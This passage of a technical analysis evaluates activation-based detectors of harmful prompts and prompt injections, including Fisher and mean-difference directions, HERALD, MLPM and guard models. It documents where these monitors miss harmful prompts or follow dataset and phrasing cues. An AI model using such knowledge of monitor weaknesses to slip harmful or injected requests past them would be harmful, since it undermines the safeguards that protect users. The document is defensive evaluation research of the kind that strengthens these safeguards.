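| Mean difference | 0.975 | 0.706 | about 200 |
| Soft-AUC | 0.982 | 0.797 | about 140 |

The study misleadingly labels the mean difference "LDA", for linear discriminant analysis, the usual name for Fisher's method. It tests no whitened direction, so its results show how well a detector can do without the covariance correction.

The soft-AUC direction is not a substitute for a Fisher direction either, because it lies 9 degrees from the mean difference on average and never more than 25, while Sadeghi and Becker's regularised Fisher directions were more than 60 degrees from it. Moving from the mean difference to the soft-AUC direction still cuts the number of missed prompts by about 30%, so the mean difference can be improved on at low false-positive rates.

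### Why AUROC hides the difference

The two fitted directions differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 0.091 in TPR at 1% FPR. Near the top of AUROC's range, a small change in AUROC corresponds to a large change in the number of missed prompts. The pattern would be similar if the scores of both classes were Gaussian with equal variance. An AUROC of 0.975 would then correspond to $\sqrt{J} = 2.77$ and therefore to a TPR of $\Phi(2.77 - 2.33) \approx 0.67$, while an AUROC of 0.982 would correspond to a TPR of 0.74.

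TPR at 1% FPR is also much noisier than AUROC, because so few benign prompts determine the threshold. For the soft-AUC direction in the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the 95% confidence interval is 0.975 to 0.986 for AUROC and 0.46 to 0.84 for TPR. Comparing the TPR of two directions in one model therefore means little at 1% FPR. The average over 12 models is more reliable, although all 12 use the same benign prompts, so their errors are partly correlated.

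### Guard models on the same prompts

Llorente-Saguer also ran three guard models (WildGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), which are separate safety classifiers, on the same evaluation set. The comparison also includes Latent Guard, a probe from Zhao and colleagues that reads the chat model's own activations. The last column gives the TPR that Gaussian scores with the same AUROC would produce.

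| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Gaussian TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.89 |
| Soft-AUC, last token of chat template | 0.993 | 0.908 | 0.87 |
| Soft-AUC, maximum over raw prompt | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 |
| Mean difference, maximum over raw prompt | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 | 0.55 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.44 |

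WildGuard misses about 3 of the 670 harmful prompts and the best direction misses about 60, so a direction does not replace a good guard model on these prompts. With the chat template, a direction comes close to Llama Guard 3, but the chat-template row covers only the four chat models.

Only ShieldGemma does much worse than its AUROC would suggest. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches 80 to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source, when the benign prompts all come from Alpaca, but only 15 to 31% when the benign prompts all come from XSTest. The rate drops because a few of the XSTest look-alikes, which are harmless prompts with alarming words, score as high as the harmful prompts and push the threshold up.

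The guards are slower than the direction. Each needs its own pass through a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which took 50 to 90 milliseconds on the study's graphics card. Using the direction adds about 4 milliseconds when the chat model is already processing the prompt, and takes 26 milliseconds on its own with these small models.

### How HERALD turns directions into a decision

Measuring the effect of whitening requires a study that fits both kinds of direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt do this for HERALD, the detector they presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. In a model with 32 layers, HERALD's Fisher directions give 32 scores per prompt, $p_1, \dots, p_{32}$, and its seven features are:

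- the final score
- the mean score
- the total rise from the first layer to the last
- the curvature, which is the average size of $p_{\ell+1} - 2p_\ell + p_{\ell-1}$
- the share of steps from one layer to the next at which the score rises
- the onset layer, the first layer at which the score passes the 90th percentile of training scores
- the score at the onset layer

For example, a prompt in a four-layer model might have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The final score is 0.4, the mean is 0.2, the total rise is 0.4 and the curvature is 0.1. The score rises at every step, so the fifth feature is 1. If the 90th percentile is 0.25, the onset layer is the third, with a score of 0.3. A network with 32 hidden units and 288 parameters takes these seven numbers and flags the prompt if its output is at least 0.5.

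Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight benchmarks with four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its average F1 was 86.3 on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 89.3 on OLMo2-7B and 84.7 on Qwen3-8B.

### What these F1 scores mean

F1 depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts, which is unusual in these benchmarks. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski et al., 2026) uses the same eight benchmarks and lists the number of harmful and benign prompts. We can use these counts to calculate the F1 of a detector that flags every prompt.

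| Benchmark | Harmful | Benign | Flag everything | HERALD, Llama-3.1-8B | HERALD, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 233 | 126 | 78.7 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| HarmBench | 239 | 0 | 100 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | 1,158 | 47.4 | 69.5 | 73.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| ToxicChat | 362 | 2,491 | 22.5 | 64.9 | 74.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 754 | 945 | 61.5 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
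| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| XSTest | 197 | 249 | 61.3 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Average | | | 70.8 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Two benchmarks contain no benign prompts, so they can't measure false alarms. In WildJailbreak, nine in ten prompts are harmful, and flagging every prompt would score 95.0. HERALD scores less than that on both Mistral (94.3) and Qwen3 (92.1). It does worst on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which are more informative because most of their prompts are benign.

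The comparison with a detector that flags every prompt assumes that HERALD's figures are ordinary F1 scores for the harmful class. Mohammad and Bayazıt call their metric "macro-averaged F1", which often means an average over the harmful and benign classes. But HarmBench has no benign prompts, so that average could not exceed 50 if the detector missed even one prompt, and HERALD scores above 97.

It is also hard to infer from F1 how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use. Mohammad and Bayazıt state that HERALD flags fewer than 1.5% of benign prompts, but this is an average over seven sets, including programming tasks and school mathematics, where there are no false alarms. On Alpaca, the set closest to everyday requests, HERALD flags 2.9 to 6.1% of prompts, depending on the model.

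### What whitening adds in HERALD

Whitening raises average F1 only slightly in HERALD, from 85.8 with mean-difference directions to 86.3 with Fisher directions on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 88.5 to 89.3 on OLMo2-7B. The gain on Llama only just reaches the level that Mohammad and Bayazıt count as significant. Random directions already score 77.2 on Llama and 79.9 on OLMo2.

Random directions score high partly because flagging every prompt gives 70.8 on these benchmarks, and partly because HERALD's small network can extract some information from 32 arbitrary projections. In Llorente-Saguer's test, a single random direction caught only 1 to 8% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. HERALD also scores 85.4 on Llama with a principal component of the harmful prompts' residuals, within a point of its score with Fisher's direction. If these residuals are deviations from the harmful mean, as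 the name suggests, that component uses no benign prompts. Two good directions could therefore easily differ in quality and still get similar scores in HERALD's pipeline.

A second experiment drops most of the pipeline and uses only the last layer's activation. It compares the Fisher direction with four trained classifiers, again by average F1.

| Model | Fisher direction | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Linear support vector machine | Random forest |
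|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 84.4 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 81.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 81.9 |

The Fisher direction has the highest score on every model, though it leads the runner-up by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. This is good evidence that a closed formula can match iterative training on these activations. It is also some evidence against large gains from nonlinear classifiers, since the neural network and the random forest can fit curved boundaries and did no better. The experiment leaves out the mean difference. Comparing it with the Fisher direction at a single layer would have shown the effect of whitening, because there would be no network to make up for a worse direction.

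### How far to trust HERALD's results

HERALD's paper contains several claims that are inconsistent with its own tables, mostly in the comparison with guard models. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beats all four guards on WildJailbreak with every chat model. It does so only with OLMo2-7B, since the best guard scores 96.9 and the other three versions of HERALD score 92.1 to 95.8. They also write in one place that HERALD trails by 2 to 4 points on OpenAI Moderation, and in another that it trails by 8.4. In the table, it trails by 8.4 with OLMo2-7B and by 12 with Llama. The slides for the talk, *HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), limit the detailed jailbreak comparison to OLMo2-7B but repeat both figures for OpenAI Moderation.

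An arithmetic error affects the paper's main conclusion. The eight F1 scores of the strongest guard, "Guard D", average 90.3, which is higher than the average for any version of HERALD. The paper gives Guard D's average as 87.8 and so ranks HERALD first with 89.3.

It is also unclear which model Guard D is. The results section uses only the letters A to D, and an appendix identifies Guard A as an Aegis model and Guard D as Llama Guard 3. But Guard D scores 96.4 on WildJailbreak, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues report 67.8 for Llama Guard 3. Guard A is a much better match, since all eight of its scores are 1 to 2 points below their Llama Guard 3 figures. The labels in the appendix may be mixed up.

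These errors don't directly affect the comparison between Fisher and mean-difference directions, which uses the same models and network throughout. But the text describes the comparison's scores as WildGuardMix results, while the numbers for the full detector match the averages over all eight benchmarks. Given these problems, the reported gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points needs an independent check.

### Distance to the class means

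Chrabąszcz and colleagues provide something close to one. They also train their detector, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), on WildGuardMix and use the same four model families. MLPM computes the mean activation of each class, called a prototype, at every layer and classifies a new prompt by which prototype is closer.

The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each step in units of the within-class spread in that direction:

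$$d(h, m) = \sqrt{(h-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-m)} .$$

Both classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which MLPM estimates with a ridge-type method. Comparing the distances is then the same as using a Fisher direction. When we subtract one squared distance from the other, the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels, and half the difference is the log-likelihood ratio for Gaussian classes:

$$\tfrac12\left[d(h, m_{\text{benign}})^2 - d(h, m_{\text{harm}})^2\right] = (\Sigma^{-1}\delta)\cdot h \;-\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(m_{\text{harm}}+m_{\text{benign}}) .$$

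This is the Fisher score minus a constant, and it is positive when the activation is closer to the harmful mean than to the harmless mean. If the two classes are equally common, applying $\sigma$ to it gives the probability that the prompt is harmful. A deployed detector needs to store only one vector and one number per layer, not the covariance matrix.

The identity holds in the worked example with variances 9 and 0.25. The benign prompt at $(4, 0)$ has a squared distance of $16/9 = 1.78$ to the benign mean at $(0,0)$ and of $1/9 + 1/0.25 = 4.11$ to the harmful mean at $(3,1)$. Half the difference is $-1.17$, which equals the prompt's Fisher score of 1.33 minus the threshold of 2.5. The probability of harm is $\sigma(-1.17) \approx 0.24$, so the detector correctly classifies the prompt as benign. With Euclidean distance, the prompt is 4 from the benign mean and 1.41 from the harmful one,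 so the detector wrongly classifies it as harmful.

Euclidean distance is Mahalanobis distance with $\Sigma = I$. By the same algebra, assigning a prompt to the nearer class mean in Euclidean distance is equivalent to projecting its activation onto the mean-difference direction and using a threshold halfway between the projected class means. Comparing Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance therefore amounts to comparing the Fisher and mean-difference directions.

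The formula printed in the paper differs slightly from this. It puts the plain distance in the exponent instead of minus half its square, which would make the farther class more probable, so at least the sign is presumably a misprint. If the distances really are unsquared, the difference between them is

$$d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{harm}} = \frac{d_{\text{benign}}^2 - d_{\text{harm}}^2}{d_{\text{benign}} + d_{\text{harm}}} .$$

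This has the same sign as the Fisher score minus its threshold, so the classifications at a single layer are the same. But the ranking of prompts can change because the denominator varies by prompt.

MLPM takes a weighted sum of the layers' probabilities. It learns the weights with a penalty on their absolute values, which sets many to zero and so selects a subset of the layers.

### MLPM's results

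The table shows average F1 over the eight benchmarks, for MLPM and for the guard models that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested.

| MLPM on | F1 | Guard model | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 90.2 | WildGuard | 88.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.3 | Granite Guardian | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.6 | Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | Aegis-Guard | 78.8 |
| | | ShieldGemma | 73.1 |

All four versions beat every guard except WildGuard, which only the OLMo2 version beats. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma rank in the same order as in Llorente-Saguer's test, which used different prompts and metrics. ShieldGemma scores only 2.3 points above a detector that flags every prompt.

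MLPM also scores 0.9 to 2.0 points higher than HERALD on each model, and it combines layers in a simpler way. On Llama, Mohammad and Bayazıt report 82.0 for an earlier classifier based on changes in activations, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues report 84.5 for what appears to be the same kind of method. Using the higher score would reduce HERALD's lead over the earlier method from 4.3 points to 1.8.

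In a more practical test, Chrabąszcz and colleagues returned a fixed refusal whenever MLPM flagged a prompt from the WildGuardMix test set. The share of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response fell from 36% to 16% with Llama and from 78% to 16% with Mistral. The share of benign prompts refused rose from 2.5% to 5.9% with Llama and from 1.9% to 6.2% with Mistral. The benefit depends heavily on how well the chat model already refuses harmful prompts. With OLMo2, the harmful response rate fell only from 21% to 15%, although MLPM has its highest F1 with that model.

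### Why the estimates of whitening disagree

Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran MLPM with both distances, once with only the last layer and once with several layers.

| Distance and layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, last layer | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Euclidean, several layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
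| Mahalanobis, several layers | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

Whitening adds 5.8 to 10.4 points at the last layer and 4.4 to 7.2 points with several layers, about ten times as much as in HERALD. The two studies' whitened last-layer scores are within about two points of each other on every model. Their results differ mostly for detectors without whitening.

HERALD probably understates the effect of whitening. Its network can partly make up for a worse direction by combining information from many layers, and MLPM's results show some of this compensation. Using several layers reduces whitening's gain from 9.1 points to 4.6 on Llama, but does not reduce it on Mistral. HERALD also scales activations to unit length before scoring, which may remove some of the variation that whitening would otherwise suppress.

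Some of MLPM's gain from Mahalanobis distance could come from better-scaled scores instead of a better direction. F1 depends on the threshold as well as the direction, and Euclidean distance can make thresholding less effective. Mahalanobis distances are in units of within-class spread, so they convert sensibly into probabilities. Euclidean distances are in the model's own units, which differ enormously between models, and the same conversion can push nearly all the probabilities towards one half or towards 0 and 1. MLPM then has less information for combining layers and deciding what to flag. HERALD's network learns from the scores themselves and can adapt to their scale.

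AUROC would distinguish between these explanations at a single layer, because it depends only on how the direction ranks the prompts. Neither study reports it for the two kinds of direction. The most useful missing measurement is TPR at 1% FPR for a mean-difference direction and a regularised Fisher direction, fitted on the same prompts and read at the same layer. The soft-AUC results suggest that even a modest improvement in the direction could matter at that false-positive rate.

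## Checking whether the direction tracks harm or the dataset

Harmful and benign prompts usually come from different datasets, so a direction can score well by tracking any difference between the datasets. Stripping the full stop from AdvBench prompts removes one such difference but leaves any that nobody has noticed. To find out what a direction tracks, an evaluator has to vary the source, wording or content of the test prompts and see how the scores change.

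### Whitening and dataset cues

Whitening gives a dataset cue more weight the less the cue varies within each class, rather than removing it. A small example shows how much this can matter on new prompts.

Suppose harm moves the activation by 2 along one axis, with a within-class variance of 1. A formatting habit found only in the harmful dataset moves it by 1 along another axis, with a variance of 0.04. The mean difference is $(2, 1)$, so the habit gets half as much weight as harm. The Fisher direction is $(2/1,\; 1/0.04) = (2, 25)$, so the habit gets 12.5 times as much weight as harm.

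The table gives the AUROC for Gaussian classes on three sources of prompts. Only the harmful prompts have the habit in the original source, no prompts have it in the second, and only the benign prompts have it in the third.

| Direction | Habit's weight ÷ harm's weight | Original source | No prompts have the habit | Only benign prompts have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
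| Ridge, $\lambda=\tau$ | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Fisher | 12.5 | >0.999 | 0.70 | 0.003 |

The Fisher direction looks almost perfect on the original source but is the worst of the three on both others. In the last column, it ranks nearly every benign prompt above nearly every harmful one. Ridge reduces the problem, but changing the prompts is a better fix. If half of the benign fitting prompts also had the habit, the class difference would shrink to 0.5 and the average within-class variance would grow to 0.165, so the habit's Fisher weight would fall from 25 to about 3.

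### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much ordinary evaluation overstates performance on new datasets. The study uses 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. Besides harmful requests and jailbreaks, the malicious prompts include attempts to extract a secret password and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or document that a model processes. Fomin trained logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the user's message.

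Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest, so every dataset appears in both the training and test sets. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, one dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
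| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

With Llama, the chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a benign one rises from 0.4% to about 9%.

Some of this gap may come from how Fomin computed the AUROC. Merging two similar datasets leaves 17. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so they have no AUROC of their own. Fomin therefore pools the scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each ranks prompts well. But accuracy on individual datasets also falls. On one dataset, half benign prompts and half jailbreaks and injections, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test split and 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. On another dataset with both malicious and benign prompts, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

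Results can differ greatly even between datasets of the same kind. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, but the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts (about 472 of 520) and 42.8% of HarmBench prompts (about 171 of 400). A prompt counted as caught if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.5. Since every prompt in these two datasets is harmful, the percentages measure recall. Fomin measured false alarms separately on the benign datasets, where the average rate was 6.8%.

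When Fomin left both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training, recall on the two combined fell from 71% to 45%, so part of the 71% came from training on one of these similar datasets and testing on the other. Recall on HarmBench was still low with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, at 46% or 52% depending on the layer, while recall on AdvBench was about 98%.

### Dataset identity in the activations

Fomin also trained a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. Using the same raw activations, it was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Cues to the source are therefore easy to find, and an obvious fix is to remove the directions that carry those cues before training.

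Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Across datasets, the effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one set of email injections to a loss of 34 points on injections in the output of software tools. Fomin tried six other remedies, including reweighting the datasets, and the best gained 0.7 points.

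Fomin concludes that the directions for dataset identity and for safety partly overlap. The overlap doesn't prove that the classifier relied on irrelevant cues, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class. A direction that tracked malice itself would also help to identify those datasets, and removing it would also lower accuracy.

### The Mahalanobis baseline

The study is mostly about logistic regression, but it includes a baseline that compares Mahalanobis distances to the two class means, as MLPM does. This makes the baseline closely related to the Fisher direction.

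| Held-out prompts | Logistic regression | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets, accuracy | 81.8% | 76.0% |
| AdvBench, recall | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench, recall | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables, accuracy | 63.1% | 32.0% |
| Injections in emails only, recall | 71.4% | 34.0% |
| Enron emails, share passed as benign | 82.6% | 92.7% |

The Mahalanobis baseline does worse overall than logistic regression, mostly on prompt injections. Each method catches 70% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, but the per-dataset figures imply that the Mahalanobis baseline flags only 3.1% of benign prompts, less than half as many as logistic regression. When Fomin raised the logistic regression threshold until the classifier flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, its recall on harmful requests fell to 64%.

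These results give no reason to prefer logistic regression for detecting harmful requests, and neither method detects them well. Llama Guard 3 caught 97% of the same requests at the same false-positive rate, but it was trained specifically for this task, and Fomin did not control which datasets it was trained on.

### Why other transfer results look better

Llorente-Saguer found much milder losses. The soft-AUC directions, fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, had these AUROCs on average over 12 small models:

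| Harmful source | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench (held out) | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench (held out) | 0.962 | 0.975 |

An AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench is largely consistent with Fomin's recall of 42.8% when the two are compared at the same false-positive rate. If the HarmBench and Alpaca scores were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.961 would give a recall of 84% at a false-positive rate of 6.8%, Fomin's average. But that average covers very different kinds of benign prompts. The classifier flagged 17% of the Enron emails and only 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of everyday instructions and questions similar to Alpaca. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the same AUROC would give a recall of 44%, close to Fomin's 42.8%.

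The close match is partly luck, because the studies used different models and HarmBench prompts. Llorente-Saguer used the 200 standard requests, while Fomin used 400 prompts, some of which are contextual. Still, the calculation shows that both numbers can be right, because a ranking can stay good on a new dataset while all its scores shift down towards the threshold. Fomin found that the threshold with the best F1 varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets.

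Changing the threshold wouldn't fix every failure. Fomin also computed AUROC for each dataset that contains both classes, and it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The lowest score was for injections in emails, code and tables, where the classifier ranked prompts so poorly that no threshold would separate the classes well.

Training data probably matters too. Llorente-Saguer fitted on blunt harmful instructions and tested on other harmful instructions. In Fomin's study, when HarmBench is left out, AdvBench is the only remaining dataset of direct harmful requests. It supplies about 1% of the malicious training prompts, so the classifier learns mostly from attacks that look quite different from direct requests. A Fisher direction fitted on such a mixture would largely track prompt injection.

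Mohammad and Bayazıt tested the effect of training data by fitting HERALD on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix. On HarmBench, F1 fell from 97.6 to 84.9 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 97.4 to 88.6 with OLMo2-7B. Their version of HarmBench has no benign prompts, so F1 equals $2R/(1+R)$, where $R$ is recall. Recall therefore fell further than F1, from 95% to 74% with Llama and from 95% to 80% with OLMo2.

The higher scores come from detectors trained on WildGuardMix, so HarmBench was a new dataset in both cases, although Mohammad and Bayazıt call those scores in-distribution. The comparison shows how much the choice of training set matters, not how much scores drop outside the training distribution. With Mistral-7B, HERALD loses 12.7 points and a classifier on the model's embeddings loses 11.2, which contradicts the paper's claim that HERALD consistently has the smallest drop of the three methods compared.

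### Sentence patterns and alarming words

Testing a detector on held-out datasets can show that it fails, but not which cue it followed. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the cues. They trained support vector machines on the last layer's activations at the last token and got at least 98% accuracy on new prompts from the training datasets. They then trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested on other datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, recall on AdvBench was 42% after training on BeaverTailsEval and 15% with ForbiddenQuestions.

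Sentence form may explain why recall was so low. Both harmful training sets consist largely of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A classifier that learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as benign would label most of AdvBench benign. The same thing happens in the last column of the whitening example, where examples carry the other class's cue.

Wang and colleagues built matched test sets to test for such cues directly, and Maruyama and Pace also used these sets. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to make each harmful prompt harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then to paraphrase these cleaned prompts into different sentence patterns. The table gives accuracy after training on AdvBench and Alpaca. The correct answer for cleaned prompts is "benign".

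| Test prompts | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Cleaned | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

With Llama, the classifier flagged 79% of the cleaned prompts but only 4% after paraphrasing. The content was harmless both times, so the sentence pattern must have caused most of the false alarms. Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network with Gemma. Both failed on cleaned prompts, with about 23 to 30% accuracy, so the problem is not specific to support vector machines. Wang and colleagues did not test a whitened direction, but the whitening example gives little reason to expect one to do better on the same training data.

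The paraphrasing experiment lacks one control. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless prompts, so a classifier that called every paraphrase benign would have scored 100%. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts too would show whether the classifier still detects them. The cleaned prompts can also be odd, like the one about bread, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacement words that look or sound similar. The classifier may have flagged some of them because they are unlike anything in Alpaca.

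Two further results are weaker evidence. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84 to 100% accuracy when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Wording is therefore enough to separate the datasets, but the probes may not have used it. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of the XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones but are harmless. A threshold set on overtly harmful prompts and ordinary benign ones could produce many such errors even if truly harmful prompts scored higher than the XSTest prompts.

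Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that alarming words alone don't determine the score. A harmful prompt was more likely to outscore one of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words, than to outscore an Alpaca prompt. A detector of alarming words would show the opposite pattern. But XSTest's prompts are mostly questions, and the direction came from harmful instructions, so sentence form could also have kept their scores low. Unusual wording is a less likely explanation, because perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.67 on the same prompts.

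Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their experiments support this for probes trained on these datasets, in which form and harm coincide, but don't show that the activations lack information about harm. When the researchers asked the same three models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100% of prompts in each of four datasets. That test did not include the cleaned prompts, and asking about safety may itself lead the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't. Still, the result suggests that better training prompts could yield a better direction.

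### Testing a new direction

The following tests can show whether a particular direction depends on its dataset. Neither these tests nor the studies above establish robustness to adversarial inputs.

The first check is to fit the direction with some harmful and benign sources left out, then report AUROC and recall at the original threshold on those sources. A large fall in AUROC is evidence that the direction tracks the dataset rather than harm. If only recall falls, the direction still ranks harmful examples above benign ones, but the threshold is wrong for the new source. The check needs several datasets with different sentence forms, because Fomin's classifier would have looked good on AdvBench alone and useless on HarmBench alone.

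The next check is to score harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The direction fails if they score about as high as harmful prompts of the same form. XSTest includes harmful prompts for this comparison, and they make it fairer than AdvBench's instructions would. HERALD's high F1 on XSTest, which contains both harmless and harmful prompts, is encouraging.

Harmful prompts in plain words, such as a request for a message that poses as someone's grandson to get their bank code, test whether the direction misses harm when there is no alarming vocabulary. If these prompts score like ordinary benign ones, the direction probably tracks alarming words or topics. It also helps to have the model classify each request as harmful or harmless, because no direction can recover harm that the model doesn't detect.

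For paraphrase, write each request in four versions that vary harm and phrasing separately:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Explain how to forge a prescription" | "Explain how to renew a prescription" |
| Question | "How do people forge a prescription?" | "How do people renew a prescription?" |

Suppose an instruction scores 2.0 when its content is harmful and 1.6 when it is harmless, and a question scores 0.7 and 0.3. Changing the content from harmless to harmful adds 0.4 to the score, while changing a question into an instruction adds 1.3. If this pattern holds over many requests, the direction mainly tracks phrasing. With a good direction, harmful content consistently raises the score, and phrasing changes it much less.

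Tests in other languages require translations of both classes, since translating only the harmful prompts would turn language into a new cue. If AUROC falls to near 0.5 in a language the model understands well, the direction depends on English wording. Both Llorente-Saguer and Wang et al. tested only English. Fomin's collection includes a set of multilingual jailbreaks with no matching benign prompts. On this set, logistic regression had a recall of 56% and the Mahalanobis baseline had 37%, but we can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the attacks using these results.

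The final check is to repeat the label shuffling used to test for fitting noise, but score held-out prompts with their true labels. Over many shuffles, the average AUROC should be close to 0.5, and the real direction should score higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. A single shuffle can give an AUROC far from 0.5. In Llorente-Saguer's study, random directions had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.74 after scores below 0.5 were reversed. An average clearly above 0.5 points to a mistake in the procedure, such as using the test labels to choose the direction's sign.

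Shuffling the labels can't reveal a dataset cue, because it breaks the labels' link to the cue as well as their link to harm. A better control is to fit a direction between two benign datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly. If this direction separates them about as well as the harmfulness direction separates AdvBench from Alpaca, then differences between datasets alone can produce the harmfulness direction's score.

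## Why the best direction for detection is not the best for steering

A direction can pass all of these tests and still be a poor choice for changing what a model does. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best for steering it, and that directions closer to the mean difference usually steer better. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, not harmfulness, but part of the explanation for their result is algebra that applies to any Fisher direction.

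### Filters and patterns

A filter is a set of weights used to extract a signal from noisy measurements. A pattern is how the measurements change when the signal changes. The distinction comes from a brain-imaging paper by Haufe and colleagues (2014), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A classifier of brain recordings may put a large weight on a sensor that picks up none of the activity of interest, because that sensor helps cancel noise in the others.

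The Fisher direction is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern. Take two-dimensional activations with

$$\delta = (1,\,0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

so that the classes differ only in the first coordinate, and the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8 within each class. The Fisher direction is

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; (1,\,-0.8).$$

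The second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5 on its own, yet its weight is 80% as large as the first coordinate's. It gets this weight because, as in the earlier example with topic, it measures noise that the score can subtract. The gap between the projected means stays at 1 while the within-class variance falls from 1 to 0.36, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88 for Gaussian classes. Statisticians call a variable that helps in this way a suppressor.

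Multiplying the Fisher direction by the covariance undoes the correction:

$$\Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1-0.64\\ 0.8-0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.36\\0\end{pmatrix} \;\propto\; \delta .$$

The same thing happens in general. To find the pattern that belongs to a probe $w$, we ask how much the activation changes on average when the score $s = w\cdot h$ rises by one. This is a regression slope,

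$$\frac{\text{Cov}(h, s)}{\text{Var}(s)} = \frac{\Sigma_T\,w}{w^\top\Sigma_T\,w},$$

where $\Sigma_T = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$ is the total covariance and $\pi$ the share of harmful prompts. Putting in the Fisher direction gives

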